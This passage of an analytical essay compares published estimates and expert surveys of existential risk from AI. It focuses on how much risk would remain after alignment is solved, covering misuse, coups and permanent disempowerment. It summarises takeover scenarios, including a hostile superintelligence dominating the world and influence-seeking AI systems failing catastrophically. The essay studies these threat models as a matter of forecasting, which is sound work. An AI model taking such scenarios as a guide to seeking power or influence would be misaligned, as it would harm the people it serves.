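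It also undermines the claim that the model gives an upper bound on the risk. Leonard Dung, another critic, argued that the model gives only an upper bound because humanity might survive in ways it doesn't list. For example, aligned AI systems might hold misaligned ones in check. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle. But the result is an upper bound only if humanity survives in every future the model counts as survival. On the looser reading, humanity doesn't survive in some of those futures, so the figure could be too low.

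A third critic, Kate Vredenburgh, raised a different kind of bad future in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), in which people survive but live very badly for a long time. The philosophers replied that either humans and AI coexist peacefully, humans control AI, or AI controls humans. They found it hard to see how either of the first two could produce lasting misery, unless people had to spend so much on controlling AI that they had only enough left to subsist. Their reply treats humans as a single party, but a dictator who uses obedient AI to keep a population in poverty is also a case of humans controlling AI.

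### An estimate with a step after alignment

A model of this kind can include residual risk if it adds a step for what happens after people solve alignment. In an EA Forum post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) replaces the four survival stories with the "Doom Train" of Liron Shapira, who runs the newsletter AI Doom Debates. The Doom Train is a list of eleven claims, each of which would be a reason not to expect doom. One claim is that once people solve "superalignment", the alignment of superintelligent AI, "we'll enjoy peace". Robins gives this an 80% chance, which leaves a 20% chance of doom after a solution.

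That 20% contributes 9.3 percentage points to the 42.2% total that Robins calls an "inside view". Robins puts the chance that AGI arrives soon at 95%. The AI could then be benign because intelligence brings moral goodness (15%), because it doesn't try to conquer the universe (25%), or because superalignment succeeds (also 20%). The chance that at least one of these holds is 49% (1 − 0.85 × 0.75 × 0.8). Multiplying the 95%, the 49% and the original 20% gives the 9.3 points.

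Robins then gives this inside view a weight of 40%. The other 60% goes to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, whose median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. The weighted average is 17.42%. If Robins had counted benign AI as survival, the inside view would have been 32.9% and the weighted average 13.7% (both derived).

Robins gives the 20% figure without defining "solved". Robins admits that the term "aligned superintelligence" leaves open whom or what the AI is aligned to, but expects most people's lives to be vastly better under any reasonable answer. The calculation also applies the same 20% to futures where nobody solved alignment and the AI turned out benign by luck. So we can't infer from the figure whether Robins would worry more about AI that obeys its owner or AI that pursues what is good.

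### A 2.6% risk from misaligned AI, and 8% from other uses

*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, an essay by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, estimates the two kinds of danger separately. It responds to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The essay lists five ways this could be avoided. The probability for each way assumes that the earlier ones have failed, and the last column is derived.

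| Way of escape | Chance that it works | Futures still without an escape |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces alignment by default | 70% | 27% |
| Better methods solve alignment | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

The essay also gives a "maybe about 8%" chance that AI is used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If the two dangers don't overlap, the implied residual risk is 8 / 97.4, or about 8%. This derived figure is conditional on misaligned AI not having killed or disempowered everyone, which is a broader condition than "alignment solved".

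In the table, alignment succeeds, by default or through better methods, in 81.9% of futures. If all the other catastrophes happened in those futures, the residual risk would be 9.8%. If they all happened in the 15.5% of futures where humanity escapes in some other way, the residual risk would be zero. The true figure is probably closer to 9.8% than to zero, since AI that can be used to end or permanently subdue humanity is likely to be powerful AI that follows instructions.

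The two estimates also cover different periods. The 8% is for the near future. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long reply to the essay, and its author told him that the 10% chance of never building superintelligence extends to "the very distant future". The residual risk over that longer period could well be more than 8%.

Harms also restated the five steps in words that the author accepted, and these show what the essay means by alignment. Alignment by default means that the large majority of AIs able to seize power pose no existential threat, though they might still behave as badly as human criminals, destabilise the world economy or drive 3% of people insane. Where better methods are needed, the AIs' creators choose to use them, and the methods work. Harms takes this to mean that the solution arrives in time and goes into every AI that matters,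 and warns that competition might prevent this if there is any alignment tax at all. The essay therefore assumes wide adoption, a tax low enough for developers to accept, and a solution that lasts. What owners do with their AI falls under the 8%, so the target is closer to intent alignment than to value alignment.

A commenter thought the essay blurred this distinction. Ordinary training might make AI systems just humane enough to spare our lives, but not to leave us a meaningful share of the future's resources. Alignment by default would then prevent extinction but not permanent disempowerment, which the 2.6% is also supposed to cover. Default alignment accounts for 63% of futures, so if a tenth of them (an invented share) ended this way, they would add 6.3 percentage points, more than the rest of the estimate.

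Harms also doubts the multiplication. The two alignment steps together give a 91% chance of success, but several of the reasons for expecting better methods to work, such as further reinforcement learning, are also reasons for expecting ordinary training to work. By the third step, ordinary training has already failed. The essay's author replies to this type of criticism that each probability already accounts for the earlier failures. But if the third step added nothing new, the result would be 8.6% instead of 2.6% (derived), so the estimate depends heavily on whether the author has fully made that adjustment.

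### Were these models only meant to measure takeover?

The essay can fairly be defended against the charge of ignoring coups and wars, because it defines its p(doom) as the chance that *misaligned* AI kills or disempowers everyone, and it reports the 8% separately. Carlsmith's total is restricted in a similar way. A calculation of takeover risk can reasonably give zero when AI systems do not take over.

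But the restriction to misaligned AI is easy to drop, and the essay drops it a few paragraphs later, when it gives odds of about 1 in 40 that AI "will kill you and everyone you love" or take the world out of human control. The author's two figures add up to 10.6% if they don't overlap, about four times the 1 in 40. The essay also compares the 2.6% with other people's estimates, such as 20% for Carl Shulman and a third for Eli Lifland, without considering which catastrophes those cover.

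The book's title is also a claim that everyone dies, whatever the cause, and Harms argues that misuse would make it true just as a mistake would. He concedes that this comes close to changing the subject, since the book is about superintelligence with strange goals of its own, but says that the case for halting AI development is stronger if misuse could kill us too. A reader deciding whether to support a halt does need to know the total risk from misuse and mistakes.

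The defence suits *AI Survival Stories* less well. The philosophers present P(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity, and they include misuse among the ways this could happen. In their replies, they say they wanted to think through how humanity survives, not list every way it might fail. Their example of an omitted failure is a nuclear war between the United States and China, brought on by an AI race that never produces powerful AI. Yet they also say in the replies that their overall estimates "fit well with industry surveys" of extinction risk from AI. If users of the model have read alignment in the looser way, this compares a figure that excludes misuse of aligned AI with survey answers that may include it.

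News reports can lose the distinction entirely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warned that some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. It then listed several people's figures together, including 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for "a catastrophic outcome". In such a list, an estimate of 2.6% would suggest that its author thinks AI is nearly safe, although the same author gives three times that probability to disasters that don't require misaligned AI.

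## A 2021 survey that asked about two kinds of success

Estimates are hard to compare partly because each author chose their own question. Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, sent the same two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. One question was about the harm from doing too little technical safety research, and the other was about the harm from AI that doesn't do what its deployers intend. Respondents weren't asked to estimate a residual risk, but many explained how they had understood the questions, and their assumptions were often quite different.

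### What the questions meant

What we call the research question was how likely it is that the future will be worth drastically less than it could have been because humanity didn't do enough technical AI safety research. The intent question was how likely the same loss is to result from AI systems failing to do, or to optimise for, what their deployers "wanted/intended".

Notes on the form defined "technical AI safety research" as good technical work on getting highly capable AI to produce reliably beneficial long-term outcomes. For the research question, respondents were meant to compare our future with that of an otherwise very similar world that puts a huge effort into such work. In the example given, ten thousand well-coordinated top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, work on safety for 200 subjective years well before AGI arrives, a total of 2 million researcher-years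 (derived). Respondents were to assume that the emulation technology changed nothing else about the world. They were not to compare our future with one in which God hands humanity a perfect program.

Bensinger had planned to ask only the research question but added the other after Carl Shulman suggested something like it. According to another note, somebody could give a lower answer to the research question than to the other if they thought misaligned AI would still be a serious danger after all that research.

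Success in the research question means that humanity learns a great deal about how to make AI beneficial, though developers may not be willing or able to use that knowledge. In the intent question, success means that deployed AI does what its deployers wanted, however that comes about. This is close to intent alignment with full adoption, but stricter than Christiano's definition, because an AI that tries to follow its instructions and fails isn't doing what its deployers wanted. Neither question sets a time limit.

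| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from too little technical safety research | 30% | 20% |
| Loss from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 40% | 30% |

Answers to both questions ran from about 2% to 98%. One person gave ranges instead of single numbers, so the averages cover 43 people.

### Risk removed and risk remaining

Both questions ask how much risk a success would remove. To find the residual risk, we would also need to know the total:

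remaining risk = total risk − risk that the success would remove

Suppose two people both answer 20% to the research question, but one puts the total risk from AI at 25% and the other at 60%. If success causes no new catastrophes, the risk that remains after the research effort is 5% for the first person and 40% for the second. The survey didn't ask for the total risk, so its 20% median fits either view. A high answer to the research question can even be a good sign for the world after a solution, since it means that research would prevent many catastrophes.

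The research question is also about an intervention and isn't conditional on success. This makes the answers more useful to a funder than most published figures, at least if respondents followed the instructions.

Bensinger's *Predict responses to the “existential risk from AI” survey*, posted a few days before the results, invited readers to guess them. One reader, Michael, supplied both numbers, putting the total existential risk from AI at very roughly 7% and answering the research question with 4%, which leaves 3% (derived). Michael gave misuse of aligned AI as an example of the remaining risk, including uses that most people would be happy with but that are still morally horrible.

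Michael had first answered 2.5%, which would leave a remaining risk of 4.5%, but changed the answer after reading the note about the ten thousand researchers. Michael thought that so many people with so much time would soon notice that the biggest remaining problems weren't technical. They would then move on to moral philosophy, political science and governance, disguising the work as technical safety if the rules forbade it. The clarifying note therefore reduced the derived remaining risk by a third, although Michael's view of the dangers hadn't changed.

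Subtracting a respondent's answer to the research question from their answer to the intent question gives a minimum for the risk they think would remain after the research effort. One MIRI researcher answered 26% to the research question and 66% to the intent question. Taken literally, these answers mean that in 66 of 100 futures things go badly wrong because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended, and that the research effort would save at most 26 of those futures. At least 40 would still go badly, either because AI still doesn't do what its deployers intended or because some other disaster happens instead. Subtracting the mean answers gives a minimum of 10% (derived).

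The true figure could be much higher, because neither question covers coups or wars in which AI does exactly what it was told. Someone who answered 10% to both questions, as three people did, might expect many such disasters or none. The minimum depends heavily on a few respondents. Five of the 43 account for half of the gap between the means, and the minimum is zero for the 14 whose answer to the research question was at least as high as their answer to the intent question. The five people with the largest gaps all commented on them, and several of those comments are about how to read the questions.

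### Four people who gave a second answer

Four respondents said how they would answer if the question meant something else. Each row below shows one person's answers to different readings of the question, with their beliefs about AI unchanged.

| Question | Reading behind the main answer | Main answer | Other reading | Other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers hand a blueprint to builders, who may ignore it | 15% | The researchers build the first AGI themselves | About 30% |
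| Intent | AI does things that are systematically bad for the future | 56% | AI departs from what its deployers actually wanted | 38% |
| Intent | Includes futures in which nobody develops advanced AI | 50% | A narrower reading without such cases | 15% |
| Intent | A disaster that careless deployers didn't expect counts as unintended | 96% | It doesn't count | 85% |

The largest change, more than threefold, comes from a respondent who reasoned that people may need advanced AI to reach anything close to the best possible future, and that such AI will get them there only if it broadly does what they want. By this reasoning, a future without advanced AI falls drastically short, and in a trivial sense the cause is that no AI did what people wanted. That respondent's 50% includes such futures, although few people would call them alignment failures.

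### Whether builders use the research

Respondents disagreed about adoption, specifically about who has to act on the research. One respondent answered 10% to the research question and 12% to the intent question, explaining that even if researchers "solve" the technical problems, the people who build AGI might not follow their advice. On this reading, the research question covers only the disasters that knowledge alone would prevent.

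Another respondent, who answered 68% and 63%, took the research question to include cases in which some people do enough research but others don't know about it, don't care or apply it badly. So if a company causes a catastrophe by ignoring a method that works, this respondent would count the case under the research question, but the previous respondent would not. Both readings are natural, because "not doing enough" research could mean that the method never existed or that humanity never did enough to get it into use.

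The respondent with the blueprint was much more optimistic about a world in which ten thousand researchers spend 200 years carefully building the first AGI than about one in which they do research for 200 years and then hand it over. This person thought the effort would reduce the risk by 15 percentage points if builders could ignore the research, and by about 30 if they couldn't. The answer to the intent question was also 30%, so the subtraction above gives a minimum remaining risk of 15% in the first case and zero in the second. A respondent who answered 20% and 50% had a similar reason for the gap, and thought work on deployment was really important but didn't count it as technical research.

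Another respondent argued that the civilisation in the example, which pauses everything for an enormous research project, must be willing to give up a good deal of competitiveness, and that this willingness would itself remove the vast majority of the existential risk from AI. The respondent therefore gave similar answers to the two questions, 25% and 30%. But the notes had said that the extra research came with no other changes to the world. The respondent was treating the research effort as evidence about the civilisation that made it, and so was conditioning on the effort instead of treating it as an intervention. A respondent who answered 20% to both questions also thought that a world with tremendous technical effort would probably put far more effort into governance and ethics, and wasn't sure how to deal with this.

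Respondents also imagined efforts of different sizes. One MIRI researcher, who answered 50% and 70%, pictured alignment research that was "much better" than ours, rather than an ideal effort by a whole civilisation.

### What research can fix

The MIRI researcher with the 40-point gap gave three reasons for it. People may solve alignment, but whoever builds the decisive system may apply the solution poorly or not at all. Aligning a system may always make it less capable, in which case competition leads to doom. Or alignment may be impossible.

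Only two of these three reasons add to the risk that remains after alignment is solved. Developers might apply a solution badly, or competition from rivals who skip it might keep them from using it. In both cases, the catastrophe comes after someone has solved alignment. If alignment is impossible, no solution ever exists, so the catastrophe isn't part of the remaining risk. The researcher didn't divide the 40 points among the three reasons. If impossibility accounted for nearly all of those points, the researcher could consistently think that a world with a solution would be quite safe.

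The widest gap, 20% against 90%, came from a respondent who thought that technical research is necessary but not sufficient, and that humanity needs a major effort on a much broader range of things. Read literally, these answers imply that at least 70% of futures would still go badly after the research effort.

Other respondents thought that technical work could help with problems well beyond alignment. One gave 10% to the research question and 5% to the intent question, because a massive effort, even one limited to technical AI research, might also solve coordination problems such as nuclear war, climate change and resisting authoritarianism. This respondent found the 10% much harder to judge, since it meant estimating all of those dangers and how far research could reduce each one. Another, who answered 73% and 70%, gave some weight to AI dangers other than misalignment that have technical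 solutions.

The word "technical" explains part of this. A respondent who answered 60% and 80% said that the 60% might rise if the word covered philosophy and social science. The ten thousand researchers could then also work on ethics, economics and the design of institutions, and might prevent some coups and conflicts that a narrower programme would not address. A forecaster who assumes that "the technical problem" is solved also has to decide what counts as technical, and a broader definition leaves a smaller residual risk.

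### What deployers want

The intent question refers to what deployers "wanted/intended", and a respondent who answered 80% and 70% said that a lot depended on how one interprets this. It might mean the values deployers have now, or the ones they would have after reflection. An AI that gives a government exactly what it asks for succeeds on the first interpretation, but may fail on the second if the government would regret the request on reflection. The second interpretation moves the question from intent alignment towards value alignment. Success would then also remove the risk of disasters that follow from foolish or cruel orders, which remains under the first interpretation.

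Reflection might not settle what people want either. A respondent who answered 15% and 50% included futures in which human preferences are so incoherent and path-dependent that robust success was never possible. Any AI could only shape people's preferences into something arbitrary and then satisfy them, and people who had reflected slightly differently would dislike the result. The respondent admitted that this wasn't quite a central example of a drastic loss. It is also a hard case for any estimate that assumes value alignment, because on this view there may be no fact about what people "really" want for the AI to pursue.

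Deployers may also have bad aims. The researcher who answered 48% and 56% noted that what deployers intend may be at odds with the value of the future, so the world could even benefit when AI systems disobey. This person assumed the survey meant AI doing things that are systematically bad for the future, and gave 38% instead of 56% on the literal wording. That is below their 48% on the research question, so the minimum remaining risk falls from 8% to zero (derived). But this respondent worries about what deployers intend, and so plainly doesn't think obedient AI would be safe. The minimum falls only because the literal intent question leaves out disasters caused by obedience.

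A MIRI researcher who answered 98% and 96% also had in mind a case in which people deliberately save a small part of the future's value, orders of magnitude less than full alignment would have achieved. AI would do what its deployers intended, but the future would still lose nearly all the value it could have had. This case accounts for the small difference between the researcher's two answers.

Respondents also had to decide how bad a future must be to count. One found "drastically less than it could have been" confusing because it might describe either a future far better than the present but not nearly as good as possible, or one in which we destroy the world. This respondent answered 20% as a compromise between the two readings and would have given a lower figure for destruction alone. The survey's title referred to existential risk, but the question's wording can also cover a pleasant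 future that wastes most of its potential, which many people wouldn't call a catastrophe.

A reader of the results wondered whether some people had also changed the questions by answering how likely a loss would be *given* too little research or misaligned AI. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that research falls short and a 60% chance of catastrophe if it does. Their answer to the question as asked should be 30%, but if they changed it in this way they would write 60%. Bensinger replied that at least one person in the field did hold views that high, and he expected that the respondents who gave such answers had meant them. He may be right, but we can't tell from the figures alone which question a person answered.

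### Who replied, and how firm the answers were

The 44 respondents were a small, non-random sample. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI to pass the survey on. About 38% of those invited answered, and nobody gave DeepMind as their affiliation. Twenty-eight respondents said they had done a lot of technical safety research, including two who had also done a lot of work on strategy or governance. Another ten said they had done a lot of strategy or governance work but not a lot of technical research, and six ticked neither box.

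Answers varied greatly between organisations. The five people who said they worked at MIRI averaged 70% and 80% on the two questions, while the 22 who named another organisation averaged about 19% and 28%. Without those five, the overall means would fall from 30% and 40% to about 25% and 35% (derived). Some groups were tiny. The Berkeley centre's average of 39% on the research question comes from two people, who answered 10% and 68%. MIRI staff made up about 15% of the people invited and 19% of the respondents who gave an affiliation, so they were not greatly over-represented. But Bensinger acknowledged that his working at MIRI, and being known to consider the risk high, might have influenced people's answers.

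Many respondents said their numbers were uncertain or might change with more thought. The one respondent who gave ranges answered 10% to 50% for the research question and 10% to 90% for the intent question. Another said that a few more hours of thought, or a change of mood, could change the answers by tens of percentage points.

Rounding can change the survey's apparent result. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim much like the research question. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations who replied, 11 (58%) did, and Bensinger wrote that this cast some doubt on the prediction. But another five answered exactly 10%, so if the prediction had said "at least 10%", 16 of 19 would have met it, or 84% (derived).

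The survey took place in May 2021, before ChatGPT, so it isn't a record of what the respondents think now. Their comments are still useful evidence of how specialists read a question about solving alignment. If specialists disagree about whether solving alignment includes putting the solution into use, or whether obeying a bad order counts as success, a forecast for a wider public needs to settle those points in its wording.

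Shah (2021), in *How we've overestimated few-shot learning capabilities*, an issue of a newsletter about alignment research, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked readers not to cite the survey as experts predicting a "30% chance of doom from AI". PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, nevertheless lists the mean for 44 AI safety researchers in 2021 in its *List of p(doom) values*. The page defines p(doom) as the chance of very bad outcomes from AI, such as the release of an AI-designed biological weapon. The survey's intent question, read literally, excludes that disaster if the people who deploy the AI want the weapon.

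## Surveys that ask for total risk or for shares of it

Bensinger didn't ask for the total risk from AI, so readers of that survey can't work out how much would remain if alignment were solved. Other surveys do ask for the total, and one also asks how it divides among causes. Multiplying the total by the share that doesn't involve misaligned AI gives the risk of human-caused disasters across all futures, including those in which nobody solves alignment. The result is therefore not the residual risk, and it doesn't show how likely a solution is.

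### Shares of a catastrophe that has already happened

For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 of them (56%) replied. Respondents had to assume that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, then estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have caused it.

| Scenario | What happens |
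|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking | Training accidentally produces many AI systems that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future |
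| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without developments in AI |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The median answer for each scenario was between 10% and 12.5%. A sixth option, for anything else, had the highest median at 20%. The first three scenarios involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% between them. (Medians can't simply be added: those for the three separate scenarios come to less than 40%.)

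The medians were similar, but individual respondents disagreed widely. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of the scenarios. Respondents' confidence was also low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

The researchers also estimated the total probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The mean was 23% and the median 10%. For the next 50 years alone, the mean was 12% and the median 5%. Clarke and colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes futures in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. A commenter objected that this mixes the risk of using AI too much with the risk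 of using it too little. The reply was that combining them made sense, because different decisions about AI could have prevented either, but that the instructions should have made this clear. Under this definition, the residual risk includes the possibility that a civilisation knows how to align AI but never dares to use it.

The 10% covers wars and misuse as well as misaligned AI, and it includes catastrophes that people survive. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, wrongly described it as the chance that "unaligned AI will result in human extinction". Someone who believed the 10% and attributed half of it to misaligned AI would put the risk from misaligned AI at 5%.

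Another question came closer to testing an intervention by asking respondents to imagine a world like ours in which people sympathetic to effective altruism, longtermism or rationalism do no further work on AI safety and governance. The mean risk estimate rose to 32% and the median to 25%. But this scenario takes effort away, and it takes away governance work along with technical work, so we can't use the answers to estimate how much risk a technical solution would remove.

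### From a share to a residual risk

A share is the probability of a particular cause given a catastrophe, whereas a residual risk is the probability of a catastrophe given a solution. In a country where almost everyone wears a seat belt, most people who die in car crashes may be wearing one, yet seat belts still make driving safer. To judge the danger from the deaths, we need to know how many people wear belts. The same is true of alignment, as Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, makes clear:

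residual risk = P(catastrophe) × P(alignment solved | catastrophe) / P(alignment solved)

Clarke and colleagues asked for the first of these three probabilities but not the other two. The share for war and misuse is only a rough stand-in for the second, because wars can happen while alignment is unsolved and takeovers can happen after it is solved.

Suppose, with invented numbers close to the survey's medians, that 10 of 100 futures end in an AI-related catastrophe, five caused by misaligned AI and five by humans. Excluding the five futures with misalignment catastrophes leaves five catastrophes in 95 futures, or 5.3%. This calculation assumes that people solved alignment in all 95. But if they solve it in only 40, and all five human-caused catastrophes happen in those 40, the residual risk is 5/40, or 12.5%.

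That is more than the 10% total. It is possible only if futures with a solution tend to be more dangerous than those without one. Here, the 60 futures without a solution contain the other five catastrophes, a risk of 8.3%. This could be true because in many of those 60 futures people may never build AI powerful enough to need aligning. But a forecaster who thinks that a world with a solution is no more dangerous than the average future can place at most four catastrophes in the 40, so their residual risk can't exceed 10%. The simple division never gives a residual risk above the total, whatever the shares, so a reader who relies on it would miss that possibility.

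The table keeps the same total and the same even split between causes. All its figures are derived.

| Human-caused catastrophes that follow a solution | Solved in 40 of 100 futures | Solved in 60 | Solved in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 12.5% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Three | 7.5% | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| One | 2.5% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

The highest figure is ten times the lowest, though respondents with any of these views would have given the same survey answers. If a rival who ignored the solution caused one of the misalignment catastrophes, each figure in the first column would be 2.5 percentage points higher.

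The even split is itself uncertain because the 20% of catastrophes assigned to "other" might also involve misaligned AI. If they did, humans would cause only 30% of catastrophes, and the simple division would give 3.2% instead of 5.3%.

The total from this survey can't stand in for the one missing from Bensinger's either. Its mean for all AI-related catastrophes was 23%, but Bensinger's respondents averaged 40% on the intent question alone, so subtraction would leave a remaining risk of minus 17%. The samples were different. One of the 43 people who gave an affiliation to Clarke and colleagues worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey. Bensinger also pointed to the answer format used by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

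### A part that seemed likelier than the whole

Even within a single survey, estimates of total risk and of part of it may be inconsistent. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues took part, 15% of those contacted. Each person who answered about extinction was given one of three questions, chosen at random. All three were about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they specified different causes or periods.

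| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

If people can't control advanced AI and this destroys them, then advances in AI have destroyed them too. The answer to the second question should therefore be no higher than the answer to the first, but its median was twice as high. No respondent saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Subtracting the second question's mean from the first's, to estimate the risk that would remain if people could control AI, gives minus 3.2 percentage points.

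The medians exaggerate the difference. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them answer 10% or more. The share who did so was 47% for one question and only slightly higher, 51%, for the other. But the difference is probably real. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the means less than 1% of the time (derived from the published standard deviations). The 2022 survey, with about 150 people per question, also had the same two medians and a wider gap between the means.

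The most likely explanation is the wording. "Future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of a route to extinction themselves, while "inability to control" gives them one, and people tend to find a danger more probable when they can picture it. Some may also have estimated how likely extinction would be *if* control failed, as one reader suspected of Bensinger's respondents. Grace and colleagues used several wordings partly to learn how much the wording matters, and they describe the answers as mostly consistent. The answers are consistent enough to show whether researchers think the risk is nearer 5% or 50%. But the residual risk depends on the difference between the total risk and the risk from loss of control, and here the estimate for loss of control is higher than the estimate for the total.

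Consistent answers wouldn't have settled the matter either, because an inability to control AI isn't quite the same as a failure of alignment. The phrase could also describe a world where every system obeys its owner but governments can't stop owners from using their systems to build weapons. A respondent who read it that way would have counted some of the risk that would remain after alignment is solved in the figure for control failures.

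Other answers show that many AI researchers take seriously the harm that people could do with AI that works as they intend. When participants rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, 73% chose substantial or extreme concern for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and just as many did for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may be concerning because it is likely or because it would be especially disastrous, so these ratings can't be turned into shares of the 5%.

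Open questions have a similar limit. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not* describes a survey in which more than 4,000 AI researchers said what worried them most about AI. But a researcher whose greatest worry is false information may still think there is a 5% chance of extinction.

The choice of respondents can matter more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used nearly the same question as AI Impacts' first one. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%, and their median fell in the 40% to 60% band. The paper attributes the gap partly to the audience being self-selected, and also to the changed question, the use of bands instead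 of free answers, and more than two years of AI progress.

The 2023 results are now three years old, and newer ones have been slow to appear. In July 2025, Grace wrote under AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". The journal version that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published that October covered only 2022 and 2023. As of January 2026, the latest posts about the survey on the AI Impacts blog were a guide to its methods and a reanalysis of the 2023 data.

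### What Summit attendees meant by disempowerment

A more recent total comes from a February 2026 survey of people due to attend that year's Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. The summit's organisers ran the survey, and 59 people agreed to make their answers public. Those 59 gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

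The question doesn't mention AI, so the 25% isn't strictly an estimate of total AI risk. One respondent thought full extinction would be hard to bring about and was thinking mainly of the indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Most attendees probably thought mainly of AI, but their answers don't show how much of the total they attributed to AI.

Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another excluded a future in which people deliberately hand over to a successor species that keeps many of their values, even if AI systems then make the decisions. A third put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that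 such a future might not be bad. Another asked how much control most of us have over our own time even today.

These readings differ most in futures where alignment has succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people solve alignment in 50 of 100 futures. Five of those 50 end in a permanent dictatorship, and in another ten people willingly hand control to AI systems that share their values. A respondent who counts only the dictatorships would put the residual risk at 10%, while one who counts every permanent loss of human control would put it at 30%, even if the two agree about everything that will happen. One survey respondent expected that "ceding control, with whatever alignment methods, will likely not go well". For that person, even a working solution would leave most of the danger in place if people used it to hand over power.

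The survey's clearest result on priorities was support for more work on a risk from obedient AI. Asked whether the field should put more or less into various problems, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as the creation of a permanent authoritarian state. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), work on this risk averaged +0.78, while work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14.

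The question was about the use of extra resources, so the answers depend on how much work is already under way and don't necessarily show that attendees consider human takeover the greater danger. Someone who thinks takeover by misaligned AI is ten times as likely as human takeover could still want the next researcher to study coups if hardly anyone else does. A commenter on the published results added that some attendees may have assumed a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another, while others may have wanted more resources for nearly every problem.

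The same commenter objected that the organisers had chosen people partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, and had given prominence to memos in which some of the cluster's most respected members called for work on human takeover. The commenter was therefore not surprised that those who attended agreed, and guessed that the cluster accounts for about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another person named five groups whose thinking lies outside it, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

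An organiser conceded that the invitations favoured certain views, as one might expect at an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much effect. The organisers had featured some memos at first but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and many people had probably completed the survey before reading any, though the organiser didn't have full data on this. The reply makes it less likely that the memos produced the 43 votes, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the guest list, because people who already believed in the danger of human takeover could have voted for more work on it without reading any memos.

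### Shares that change with the condition

None of these surveys asked people to assume that alignment had been solved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 under a different assumption, that AI progresses either slowly or rapidly until 2030. If progress is slow, the median expert gave a 2% chance that by 2100 there will be an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. If progress is rapid, the median was 10%.

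The institute also asked about catastrophes of that size from any cause, and worked out what share of the risk each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 30% with slow progress and 67% with rapid progress. The shares in the survey by Clarke and colleagues would presumably also change if respondents had to assume that technical alignment was solved, with misaligned AI accounting for less of the remaining catastrophes and war and misuse for more. The size of the change would depend on the solution, so respondents would need to know what it was like before they could answer.

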